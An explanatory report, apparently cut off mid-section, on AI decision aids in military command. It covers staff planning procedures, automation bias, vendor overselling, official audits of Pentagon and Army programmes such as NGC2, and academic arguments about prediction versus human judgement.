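# AI decision aids in military command: human-machine teaming, reliance and overselling

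## What commanders decide and what an AI decision aid does

A decision support system, or decision aid, is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person still has to make. Armed forces have used such software for decades. Air defence crews, for instance, rely on it to spot and track objects in the sky. Older aids follow rules that a programmer wrote, while many recent ones learn patterns from large bodies of data. Some use language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can write a summary or a plan. Armed forces hope these aids will bring faster and better decisions, but critics suspect that makers and buyers have oversold them. Assessing these views requires knowing what commanders and their staffs do without the software.

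### Command, staffs and the making of a plan

Command and control, or C2, covers the authority, people, procedures and equipment by which a commander directs forces. The U.S. Army's basic manual on the subject, *ADP 6-0* (2019), centres C2 on the authority of one designated person, supported by a system of staffs, networks and command posts. In *AI in Military C2-Systems*, an article from a NATO research centre, van Rijn, Saylam and colleagues report that some scholars find such official definitions circular and too focused on control. They cite an alternative from Carol McCann and Ross Pigeau, for whom command is a "creative expression of human will" in pursuit of a mission, while control consists of the structures and processes that command devises to manage risk. Under these definitions, software belongs to control, and the debate about AI concerns how far control can extend into command.

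At the tactical level, units plan and fight particular engagements. Above it are the operational level, where commanders combine engagements into a campaign, and the strategic level, which concerns national aims. The main tactical units here are the battalion (several hundred soldiers), the brigade (a few thousand) and the division (ten thousand or more). The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) lists decisions that only a commander can make, including committing the reserve, changing the mission, launching a high-risk operation and using irreplaceable resources. The many smaller tasks fall to the staff, the officers and soldiers who gather information, work out options and write the orders.

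American staffs plan in seven steps, and other NATO armies use similar sequences:

1. Receipt of mission. An order arrives from the headquarters above. The staff collects maps and documents and works out how much time it has.
2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the order requires and what the situation allows: enemy, ground, weather, civilians, its own forces. The commander states an intent and approves the criteria for judging plans.
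3. Course of action development. A course of action is one candidate plan for carrying out the mission. Each must be feasible, worth its cost, lawful and suited to the problem, different from the others, and complete.
4. Course of action analysis. The staff plays each candidate against the enemy's likely moves, often in a war game of action, reaction and counteraction.
5. Comparison. The staff scores the candidates against the criteria, commonly in a table.
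6. Approval. The commander chooses.
7. Orders production. The staff writes the order, issues it and hands the plan to the people who will run the fight.

Commanders and their staffs have limited time for all of this. A commander should leave at least two-thirds of the available time to subordinate units, so a battalion with 24 hours before an attack has at most eight for its own planning. By the U.S. Army's rule of thumb, about four of those go to the last four planning steps. For a moderately trained staff, the Army guide allows 30 to 45 minutes to set up a war game, the same again for the first turn and 30 minutes for each further turn. A four-turn war game therefore takes two and a half to three hours, so the staff has time to test one plan but hardly two.

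Real staffs often fall short of the manual. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on large-scale combat, reports that trainers observing American division headquarters in exercises saw plans go from development straight to targeting without a war game. Battalion planners are often young and inexperienced, according to Scott's *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* (2024). In *Planning*, Pitts (2025) recalls a rehearsal in Germany for a night attack in which four companies would use one route. When a company commander asked in what order they would march, the senior officers realised that nobody had decided. A fair test of a decision aid compares it with hurried, partly untrained staffs like these, but the same staffs will also have to catch the aid's mistakes.

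### Six jobs for software

Decision aids serve different parts of this work, and products often combine several of the functions below.

| Function | What the staff gets | Usual technique |
|---|---|---|
| Fusing and displaying data | One map of friendly and enemy positions | Databases, and statistical matching of reports to tracks |
| Detecting objects | Marked vehicles, people or buildings in images | Neural networks trained on labelled pictures |
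| Matching weapons to targets | A list of which unit could strike what, and with which weapon | Rules and mathematical optimisation |
| Generating courses of action | Candidate plans, sometimes ranked | Search and optimisation; more recently language models |
| Simulating outcomes | Estimated losses, timings and movements | Models of movement, weapon effects and attrition |
| Drafting documents | Summaries, briefings, draft orders | Language models |

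*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) uses a coarser division into aids that describe, predict or prescribe. It also separates rule-based software from software that learns. A rule-based program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed always gives the same answer for the same input, and anyone can check the formula. How a learning system gets from input to output is often hard to follow, and the result depends on the data used to train it.

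Some of these functions are also easier to test than others. Engineers can test a detector on pictures whose contents they already know, but they can't check a recommended course of action this way, because only one plan is carried out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a shell will land, from predictions about people, for which good models and direct observations are lacking. Data about combat are scarce, and no amount of data removes the uncertainty about what the enemy will do next. Language models can also produce wrong information in a confident tone, with made-up reasons to support it.

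Even the shared picture on a plain map display can be wrong because of late reports, enemy deception or simple mistakes, according to the U.S. Army manual. The commander has to apply judgement to turn that picture into understanding.

### One decision, followed through an aid

Suppose that at ten past four in the morning a brigade is defending a river with two fords, one in the north and one in the south. Its plan contains a decision point, which is a choice that the staff has foreseen. If an enemy tank company starts to cross in the north, the commander decides whether to send the reserve there.

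A drone over the north ford sends video, a radar picks up moving vehicles, and a battalion radios in what its sentries hear. Cloud has grounded the drone in the south, and the last report from there is forty minutes old. People made the most important choices about the incoming data hours ago, when they decided where the sensors would look.

A detection model marks eleven shapes in the video as tanks, with confidence scores from 0.61 to 0.94. It hides everything below 0.6, a threshold someone set in advance. An analyst can open the video and remove a doubtful shape. Fusion software then combines the shapes with the radar tracks and draws a single map symbol for a tank company at the north ford. The confidence scores no longer appear at this stage unless the designers kept them on the screen. The intelligence officer can still inspect the shapes and radar tracks behind the symbol if something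 prompts her to.

Next the aid ranks three options. It gives each a score out of ten on three criteria, multiplies by the weights and adds up.

| Option | Stops the crossing quickly | Spares own troops | Keeps the south covered | Total, weights 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | Total, weights 0.5 / 0.2 / 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the reserve north | 9 | 6 | 1 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Shell the ford, hold the reserve | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
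| Wait and scout the south | 2 | 8 | 9 | 4.6 | 5.3 |

Moving a tenth of the weight from one criterion to another changes the recommendation, even though the situation at the river is the same. In the manual process, the staff proposes criteria and weights during mission analysis, before it has any plans to favor, and the commander approves them. In an AI aid, the criteria and weights may be on a settings page that no one in the command post has opened.

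The commander can ask for the video, question the scores, change the weights, choose a lower-ranked option or think of one that isn't on the list, such as moving the reserve halfway. She has time for one or two of these before the tanks are across. She should worry most about whether the northern crossing is a feint, and the aid has almost no fresh data on that. After she decides, a language model drafts the order, and the operations officer checks unit names and map references before it goes out.

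### Weapons, tools and teammates

If the same software had sent its top-ranked fire mission straight to the guns, it would have been part of an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects targets and applies force without human intervention. A decision aid gives its output to a person. The distinction is less clear in a command post than in these definitions, because a commander who approves every recommendation within seconds makes the decision mostly in name. Nadibaidze and colleagues make this point about humans "in the loop", and they also distrust the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps.

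Armed forces like to call this arrangement human-machine teaming, which differs from using a tool or supervising a machine. A tool, like the range calculator, does one thing on request. A supervised machine carries out a task by itself while a person watches and steps in when needed, as with an air defence system in automatic mode. In a human-machine team, people and software share one task, and somebody has designed the division of work in advance. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, also call for a partnership in which both sides adapt to each other and the software's freedom to act grows or shrinks with the situation.

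Maathuis and Cools put the idea into equations. In their model, the authority delegated to the software changes at a rate equal to 0.45 times the human's trust, plus 0.35 times the awareness that the two share, minus 0.25 times the uncertainty of the surroundings. Their invented case is a cyberattack on an air defence network in a coastal city, where planners must weigh harm to civilians against military advantage. With starting values of 0.40 for trust, 0.25 for shared awareness and 0.35 for uncertainty, the rate is 0.18. Authority therefore rises slowly for about half an hour of simulated time, then dwindles as uncertainty causes trust to collapse. Maathuis and Cools chose all these values themselves and no officers took part, so the exercise makes the concept precise but does not show that such a team would work. They also cite an experiment with a search-and-rescue robot in which people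 came to understand their machine partner better, but the team did not necessarily perform better.

Researchers who design human-machine teams commonly require the software to be observable, so that people can see its status and what it is about to do; predictable, so that they can plan around it; and directable, so that they can change what it does while it works. The river aid is not very observable if it hides the detection scores and the age of the southern report.

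The three conditions are good engineering, but a well-built car meets them too, and that doesn't make it a teammate. A human teammate cares whether the mission succeeds, may notice unasked that a colleague has missed something, and answers for mistakes to a commander or a court. Software has no stake in the outcome and can't be punished, and calling it a teammate encourages people to give it trust that a colleague would have to earn. Defenders of the word can reply that it has the real benefit of making designers think about handovers, interruptions and explanations, which a tool-maker might neglect. That benefit remains if "team" describes only how work is arranged and implies nothing about the machine's character.

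### Following advice and rejecting it

However people label the relation, each piece of advice can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or reject it.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Good outcome from relying on the aid | Lost benefit; as a habit, a sign of algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Error of commission; as a habit, a sign of automation bias | Good outcome from overruling the aid |

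Automation bias means following machine advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion is the opposite, rejecting machine advice that is more reliable than one's own judgement. An error of omission falls outside the table because there is no advice to follow. For example, the aid gives no warning about the south ford, and the staff concludes from this that nothing is there.

One bad outcome proves neither fault. Take an aid that answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 times in 100, and an officer who alone would be right 75 times. If he always follows it he makes ten errors of commission, and he has still done better than he would have unaided. Now let him overrule it 20 times at random. On average he throws away 18 right answers and catches 2 wrong ones, which leaves him with 74. Overruling raises the number of right answers only if more than half of the overruled advice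 is wrong, and for that he needs some information or insight that the aid lacks. (The sum treats all errors as equal. Shelling a refugee column and missing a tank are not.)

Calibrated reliance means relying on an aid as far as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. That accuracy is hard to judge because, as CSET points out, AI systems tend to fail in settings unlike their training data. A detector that scored 90 per cent in a desert may do far worse in a wet forest, so an officer who knows only the 90 per cent figure can't tell how far to rely on it there.

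### What counts as overselling

Overselling means claiming more for a system than its tests support. The claims come in four kinds, and evidence for one kind does not support the others.

A claim that a decision aid is faster means that the staff reaches a decision sooner with it. The right measure is the time from receiving the order to issuing the plan, including the time people spend checking the output. A program that produces ten courses of action in a minute saves no time if the staff needs all night to read them.

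An aid improves accuracy if people using it are right more often, or produce better plans, than the same people working on the same problems without it. Testing this requires labelled images for detection and expert graders or a simulation for plans. The result for plans is only as good as the graders or the simulation.

A claim overstates an aid's scope when it applies a test result to terrain, enemies, larger units or tasks that the test did not cover. For example, a good score at finding vehicles in drone video is not evidence that an aid can help a commander choose a scheme of manoeuvre.

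Readiness concerns whether ordinary units can use the system now, with their own networks, data and training. Writers on the subject easily slip from describing what systems will do to describing what they do now. Van Rijn and colleagues list many unsolved problems with data and explainability, but still write that language models "will improve communication and coordination among teams", and they give no measurement for it. A demonstration with the maker's engineers in the room shows that the software can run, but it is weak evidence that a battalion staff could use it after two days awake and without a network connection.

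## What earlier and current programmes promised, and what official reviews found

In 1970 William Westmoreland, then chief of staff of the U.S. Army, predicted an automated battlefield network that would help tactical commanders make "sound and timely decisions". Reynolds (2022), in *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding*, traces that promise through later American programmes to the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for joint command and control, which used much the same language. Several of those programmes, all older than today's language models, tried to automate part of the planning.

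### Planning software before language models

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative in the early 1980s, partly out of fear of Soviet competition and Japanese computing. It ran for about a decade and cost about a billion dollars. In its founding document, DARPA promised "intelligent capabilities for planning and reasoning". One part of the initiative was a Navy battle management system, which was supposed to help commanders make sense of fast-changing situations, draw up options and cope with uncertainty. It used expert systems, for which programmers interview specialists and write down what they know as if-then rules. The software then chains the rules together to reach a recommendation. Reynolds reports mixed results, which he blames on technical roadblocks and a shortage of money. Expert systems also have rules only for situations the specialists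 thought to describe, which is a serious weakness in war because an enemy has every reason to create others.

CADET, the Course of Action Display and Evaluation Tool, had a much narrower aim. Carnegie Group, a Pittsburgh company, started work on it in 1996 with Army small-business funding. Brigade officers still thought up the course of action and entered it as a sketch, with the units on both sides, the main activities and a digital map. CADET then filled in the detail, using a model of the smaller tasks that each type of task involved. If the sketch showed a battalion seizing a bridge, the software might add an approach march and artillery fire. It looked for a route that was quick and not too exposed, assigned units and times, and used rules to predict the enemy's likely reaction and add a counter-move. It also estimated losses, fuel and ammunition use, and added tasks to resupply or rebuild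 a unit when these were high. Its main output was a synchronisation matrix, a chart of which unit does what, where and when.

In 2000 an Army laboratory tested a planning package built around CADET on eight majors and lieutenant colonels, after giving them four hours of training. Half planned by hand and half used the software, then they swapped for a second scenario. The officers were generally satisfied and changed little in what the software produced. The experimenters took the few changes as agreement with the plan, but they could also mean that the officers didn't check it very hard. Only a test with deliberate errors in the plan could show which explanation was right.

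CADET's developers later compared matrices made with the software against those that staffs had drawn up for five scenarios in past Army exercises. Each staff matrix had typically taken four or five officers three to four hours, or about 16 person-hours. A retired officer using CADET needed less than two minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of review and light editing, or roughly 0.4 person-hours. Nine serving officers graded all the matrices without knowing which came from the software, and the average grades for the two sets were statistically indistinguishable.

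That is a fortyfold reduction in labour on one planning step, with no measurable loss of quality. But only one person operated the software, and failing to find a difference across five scenarios doesn't prove there was none. The judges graded charts, and a plan that looks good on a chart can still fail in battle. The comparison also left out the time people took to decide what the brigade should do.

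Carnegie Group's work on CADET ended in 2002. It influenced RAID, a DARPA programme that began in 2004 and tried to reason about an opponent's moves in real time. The Army and the Marine Corps adopted technology from RAID, though apparently for training and wargaming rather than for command posts in combat. CADET was more likely held back by the input it needed than by poor output, which the blind comparison suggests was not the problem. Officers had to enter every unit and activity, or another system had to supply them in the right form.

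Deep Green, a DARPA project from around 2008, aimed at the harder problem of forecasting. A commander would sketch a plan on a screen, and a component called Blitzkrieg would simulate the battle from the current situation to show where the plan might lead. Another component, Crystal Ball, would rate these possible futures for likelihood, usefulness and flexibility, show the commander the best choices, and update the model as field reports came in.

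The number of possible battles grows quickly with each turn. If each side has five moves to choose from, there are 25 combinations per turn and about 390,000 possible battles after four turns. Faster computers help with handling that many possibilities, but much less with guessing which move the enemy will choose. A wrong report of the enemy's current position also makes every projection that starts from it unreliable.

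Neither component changed how army staffs plan. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) still describes staffs developing courses of action by hand, usually on PowerPoint slides. Scale AI sells a replacement, so it has a reason to make current practice look outdated, but the Army's own planning guide sets out much the same manual steps.

### What makers and officials claim now

Scale AI supplies training data and AI software to companies and to the Pentagon. It argues that agents, which are language models set up to carry out several steps and use other software by themselves, will succeed where earlier software failed. One of its systems would sort alerts from sensors. Another, a prototype called Thunderforge, would generate courses of action and test them in simulations, and two American theatre commands are trying it out. *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, by two of the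 company's managers (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), makes the same argument more briefly.

Vannevar Labs, another AI company, demonstrated its agents at SOF Week 2026, a special operations event in Tampa. *Two Minutes Instead of Days*, an article in Inside Unmanned Systems, reports that the presenter used an invented crisis in Lebanon in which a task force had to protect embassy staff on a ten-mile journey to an airport. A planner asked for ways to distract the threat, and the tool returned several concepts, with their risks, in about fifteen seconds.

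Army leaders talk in similar terms about their own new network, as General James Rainey does in the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* and Army Secretary Dan Driscoll does in Army Times' *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*.

| Claim | Source | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A prototype aims to make planning "an instantaneous, evergreen process" | Scale AI | Speed |
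| Agents shorten analysis and make it "more accurate" | Scale AI | Speed, accuracy |
| "agentic systems deliver every option" | Scale AI | Scope |
| "The technology to achieve this advantage exists today" | Tadross and Jonker | Readiness |
| Research that took officers days now takes a fraction of the time | Vannevar Labs, in Inside Unmanned Systems | Speed |
| An agent for searching Navy chat rooms was working nine days after the request | Vannevar Labs, in Inside Unmanned Systems | Readiness |
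| The side that senses, processes and strikes "the fastest, wins" | Driscoll, in Army Times | Speed |
| The Army is delivering what soldiers need, "ready for the fight" | Rainey, in the U.S. Army announcement | Readiness |

Scale AI's claim that the technology exists today doesn't fit well with its own paper, which reads like a fair description of a prototype. The paper calls planning by agents "nascent", says the company's two systems should come online "in the near future", and acknowledges that "standard metrics for AI reliability remain immature". Tadross and Jonker also use the future tense, describing agents that "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight.

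Scale AI compares its agents with the planning of theatre-level operations, which can take two years and fills binders that are out of date when they arrive. Software that improves this process might do very little for a battalion with eight hours to plan. Nobody can promise "every option" either, because a commander may think of one that the software didn't list.

Vannevar's fifteen-second figure covers the time to generate the concepts but not the time to check them. The presenter also said the software completes roughly 60 per cent of a targeting package. Someone has to complete the other 40 per cent, and the figure does not measure how much of the first 60 is correct. Inside Unmanned Systems notes that the company offered its nine-day figure without further documentation. Driscoll's statement is a theory about how battles are won, and even a very fast staff gains no advantage if it fires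 on decoys.

### What auditors and testers found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has more than once reviewed the Pentagon's broadest effort in this field, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). The effort began in 2019 with the aim of connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter". Analysts in American operations centres often have to read data off several screens and type it into another system, a practice known as "swivel chair" analysis. CJADC2 was meant to bring the data together so that software, including AI, could work on all of it.

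GAO's *Battle Management* (January 2023) found that the Pentagon and the Air Force were still defining the effort. In GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a senior Air Force official said that people now largely regarded the original idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. The Pentagon had asked for more than $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in fiscal year 2025, but it had no framework for guiding the investment or measuring progress. Each service was building its own systems. Overly strict classification kept data from being shared. Officials knew of nobody working on that problem, and CJADC2's leaders told GAO it was beyond their purview. The Pentagon accepted two of GAO's three recommendations in full and the third in part.

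GAO also found briefing documents stating that CJADC2 was not a programme with established cost, schedule and performance benchmarks. There are good reasons to treat a broad reform that way, but because nobody wrote down what CJADC2 should achieve and by when, nobody can work out how far it has fallen short.

Individual systems do get tested by the Pentagon's independent office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which judges whether equipment works in the hands of the troops who will use it. One recent example is the Army's Command Post Computing Environment, which is conventional command software. DOT&E found it "operationally effective" because it gave commanders and staffs a better picture of the situation, but "not operationally suitable" because of problems with reliability, training and usability. The Army still approved it for fielding in January 2022. DOT&E's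 *Command Post Computing Environment/Tactical Server Infrastructure (CPCE/TSI)* describes a later test in which the software held up against cyberattack when trained Army defenders were protecting it.

DOT&E's *Deliberate and Crisis Action Planning and Execution System (DCAPES) Increment 2B* reports that Air Force testers departed from the agreed plan when they tested this system for planning deployments from February to September 2024. They failed to collect the data DOT&E needed to judge whether the system was effective, suitable or secure. The Air Force approved the system for full deployment that December.

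DOT&E has since shrunk. In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that he expected to save $300 million a year, arguing that the office had redundant functions that slowed the fielding of weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office went from 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has an entry for the Army's older command-post software but none for Next Generation Command and Control, the Army's main current effort. That may only mean that the new system was still a prototype.

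### The Army's Next Generation Command and Control

Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, has four layers: radios and satellite links at the bottom, then computers and cloud storage, then a common store of data, and at the top the applications that soldiers use, some of them with AI. In July 2025 the Army gave Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, about $100 million to build a prototype with partners including Palantir and Microsoft.

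On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, wrote an internal memo about its security. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, as quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also hosted outside companies' applications that the Army had not checked. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the platform as "very high risk" because an enemy could probably get in and stay unnoticed. Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*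 quotes a further complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process that helped the Army rank and reduce its security risks. These replies and the memo can all be true, since prototypes have flaws and engineers fix them. But Palantir's reply covered only its own platform, while much of the memo concerned access across the whole system and applications from other firms.

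Chiulli assessed the security of NGC2, not whether it leads to better decisions, but the two are connected. An intruder who can change the data can change what an aid recommends. Without a log, no investigator could reconstruct what a commander had on the screen before giving an order.

Anduril published more favourable evidence on 30 September. In a live-fire exercise in Colorado, soldiers had fired 26 howitzer missions with its software alongside crews using the older system. Anduril described "one team struggling with delays, the other firing digitally in seconds". A side-by-side trial is better evidence than a stage demonstration, but this is the maker's own account, and "delays" is not a measurement. Passing a fire mission to a gun is also a much simpler job than choosing a course of action.

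In one of the later trials, the 4th Infantry Division met 11 of 13 critical objectives, though one piece of software wasn't ready, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Congress wanted more proof, and a defence bill covered by The Washington Times (2025) in the same month would have withheld half of the programme's development money. Officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that teams now scan new software continuously and review every application's code before adding it, while Army Cyber Command assesses the system's defences alongside the trials. These procedures address the complaint about unchecked applications, but they don't establish how many flaws remain.

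The largest test took place in July 2026, when about 10,000 soldiers spent ten days in the Mojave Desert. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* said it was about "decision speed at the operational level, at scale". Afterwards, people praised more basic things. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said in Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) that what "really worked" was the shared view of where his soldiers were and where the enemy seemed to be. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), whose reporter spent four days there and spoke to dozens of soldiers, officials and vendors, found that troops at the tactical level considered the live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful. But hardware overheated, and some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections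 also failed fairly often, and applications didn't show all the data troops needed.

Ellis called the system "ready, but not done", and the Army began extending it to other units. In September, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reported the first of these deliveries to replace an older network. In October the Army awarded Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion to continue developing the data layer. The commander of I Corps, which covers the Pacific, told reporters that getting NGC2 to his whole formation by the end of fiscal year 2027 depended on money he didn't control (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

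The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found no detailed schedule of which units would get the system each year and no estimate of the effort's total lifetime cost. Equipping the first division alone cost more than $1 billion. GAO approved of how the Army collects soldiers' feedback and revises the design, and the Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations. According to the audit, the Army's own testers concluded from a trial in early 2026 that AI applications had advanced and the communication links had held up, although the trial hadn't pushed the links to their limits. The testers postponed work on how the data layer copes with jammed or broken connections until later events.

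### Whether past disappointment predicts more of it

A defender of the new aids can reply that most of this history concerns a different technology. CADET could break down a task only if somebody had written a model of it. A language model can read an order in ordinary English, propose options for a situation no programmer foresaw, and write code to query a database or run a simulation. Reynolds published his sceptical essay in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, and some of the weaknesses he lists belong to models nobody would use today. Even then, he accepted that the algorithms, hardware and data had improved a great deal since the 1980s.

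Histories of failure are also selective. SAGE, a computer-run American air defence network, was in service from the late 1950s until the early 1980s. Some of the failures had little to do with AI. According to a 2012 RAND assessment that Reynolds cites, rushed timelines and changing goals hurt the Army's Future Combat System, a plan dating from the late 1990s to link vehicles, robots and commanders over one wireless network.

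However, the same RAND assessment also supports the opposite view. It found that the Future Combat System struggled to fuse data automatically into a shared picture of the battlefield, which is now a goal of CJADC2 and NGC2. CADET is even stronger evidence against the optimistic view, because staffs kept planning by hand even though its drafts had earned grades similar to those of their own plans.

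The Army's budget request for fiscal year 2026 suggests that it sees the problem similarly. Of the roughly $3.3 billion that GAO counted for NGC2, about $2.95 billion, or 89 per cent, was for computers, storage, radios and other links. The remaining 11 per cent was for the data and application layers, which contain the AI. The split shows how much has to be in place before an AI application can help anyone in the field, though it doesn't measure the difficulty of each part, because hardware is expensive.

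Better models will remove some of the old obstacles. They can convert data between formats, which saves analysts much retyping, and they could have turned an officer's spoken plan into the structured input that CADET needed. But they can't declassify a report or send it over a jammed radio link. They may also make testing harder, because a program that accepts any request can fail in far more ways than one that only fills in a matrix, and the Pentagon now has fewer people to look for those failures.

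The record is therefore a better guide to how long tactical units will wait for dependable aids than to what the new models can draft. Joe Welch, who is in charge of the Army's command-and-control purchases, said after the desert test that it was "more straightforward" to supply data and applications to higher headquarters than to get the right radios and computers to the units below them. If he is right, a corps staff in a building with good network connections will benefit well before a battalion in the field.

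## Arguments about what machines can and cannot contribute to command

An army would have to decide how much of a commander's thinking to delegate to software even if its radios worked and its data were complete. Theorists disagree about how much, partly because they disagree about what a decision consists of.

### Prediction and judgement

The best-known account comes from an economist, Avi Goldfarb, and a political scientist, Jon Lindsay. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction here means filling in missing information from the information at hand, so it covers recognising a tank in a picture as well as forecasting where the tank will go. Judgement means settling what matters and how much, which economists call setting the payoffs. The argument then runs:

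1. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper and faster.
2. When a good becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. Cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.
3. People use predictions together with data and judgement.
4. In war, data are unreliable and judgements are hard and disputed.
5. Armed forces that rely more on AI will therefore need good data and human judgement more than before.

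Suppose a brigade commander has to decide whether to send her reserve to the north ford of a river, and a decision aid puts the chance that the northern crossing is the main attack at 60 per cent. She still has to judge how bad each mistake would be. If she holds the reserve back and the attack is real, she loses ground she values at 10 points. If she sends it north and the crossing is a feint, the enemy takes the south and the road to the field hospital, a loss she puts at 20. Holding has an expected loss of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and sending has one of 0.4 × 20 = 8, so she holds. If she put that second loss at only 10, sending would have an expected loss of 4 and she would send the reserve.

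Improving the 60 per cent estimate cannot establish what the hospital road is worth, which supports the division. But better prediction can sometimes make a dispute about values irrelevant. If a better aid raised the estimate to 80 per cent, sending the reserve would be right on either valuation, and her officers would no longer need to agree on the road's value.

Goldfarb and Lindsay don't think AI is useless in war. Where people can state in advance what to do in each situation, a machine can apply one judgement many times. Where they can't, somebody has to make a fresh judgement for each prediction, and that somebody is often junior. The value of the software depends on both the data and the judgement:

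| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear judgement | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| Difficult judgement | People and machines together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

An enemy can change how well a task suits a machine. Once an aid becomes good at spotting tanks in columns, a competent opponent stops moving them in columns, and the plentiful data no longer reflect how his tanks move.

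Language models make the division between prediction and judgment harder to apply. Goldfarb and Lindsay published their essay in 2020 and a journal version, *Prediction and Judgment*, in early 2022, before ChatGPT. An officer can now ask a model for a plan, and the answer will trade casualties against time even though nobody has specified how much each matters. A defender of the division can reply that the model is still only predicting what people would typically write about such a trade-off. Even if so, the commander gets the forecast and the valuation in the same paragraph and may notice only the forecast. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, makes the similar complaint that decision aids in general structure the choice before the human considers it.

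The division between people and machines is easier to defend as a claim about who has the authority to decide than as a claim about what machines can do. A model can write a sensible paragraph on how many soldiers it is worth losing for a bridge, but no one has given it the right to decide. The forecast that human judgement will become more valuable is less certain, because an army short of time might accept the model's valuations and use less judgement of its own.

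### Novelty, deception and the speed of the loop

John Boyd, an American air force colonel, described fighting as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the "OODA loop". Many soldiers take this to mean that the faster side wins, which is also the Army secretary's argument for the new command network. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, objects that this reading leaves out most of Boyd's idea. Orientation is how a commander makes sense of events, drawing on experience, culture and new information, and it affects where she looks. If the staff at the river has already wrongly settled on a northern attack, it sends its drones north and the aid finds tanks there. Each cycle makes the mistake look better supported, and faster software speeds up the process.

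Johnson adds that war rarely repeats itself, small events can have large effects, and an enemy tries to change the rules. He concludes that AI can't reliably complement human understanding in command, let alone replace it, and he doubts that it can handle even routine tasks in fast-moving combat. Goldfarb and Lindsay are less skeptical and want people and machines to share intelligence work and planning. Johnson's conclusion is stronger than his reasons support, because human orientation can be badly wrong and an aid could help by listing the facts that don't fit the staff's current view.

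In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023), Hunter and Bowen argue that command requires abduction, or finding the best explanation for a puzzling set of facts. For example, if tanks are crossing a ford with no bridging equipment or fuel trucks behind them, a commander might infer that the crossing is a feint. Machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from many past cases, and they argue that neither kind of reasoning can replace the other. They therefore conclude that more data and computing power would not help, even at the tactical level.

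The weak point in the argument is that it infers what a system can do from how it learned. Officers also learn from past cases, and language models trained on past text can propose a feint as the explanation when someone describes tanks without fuel trucks. Tests are needed to show whether the models propose good explanations often enough.

This reply does not resolve the worry about novelty. In AlphaDogfight, a 2020 contest of simulated air combat in which an AI beat a human F-16 pilot, a simpler threat fooled software that had adapted to complex ones. Hunter and Bowen cite this weakness, with approval, from Goldfarb and Lindsay's work. If an army gives every brigade the same aid, the enemy has only one system to study.

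The computer scientist David Parnas raised a related objection in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel on battle-management software for President Reagan's planned missile shield. He argued that such software has to rely on assumptions about enemy weapons, and the enemy can make some of them false on the day of battle. Nobody can test the software under realistic conditions beforehand. Military software also becomes reliable through repairs in the field, with programmers flying out to ships by helicopter, and a missile war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, thinks Parnas's objection still holds. The first two points apply fully to a brigade's decision aid. The third applies less, because engineers can correct the aid between battles and a commander can ignore it during one.

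### Scope, data and the people using the aid

Other critics ask where a particular aid is likely to fail, without setting a limit in principle on what machines can do. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives commanders three things to check.

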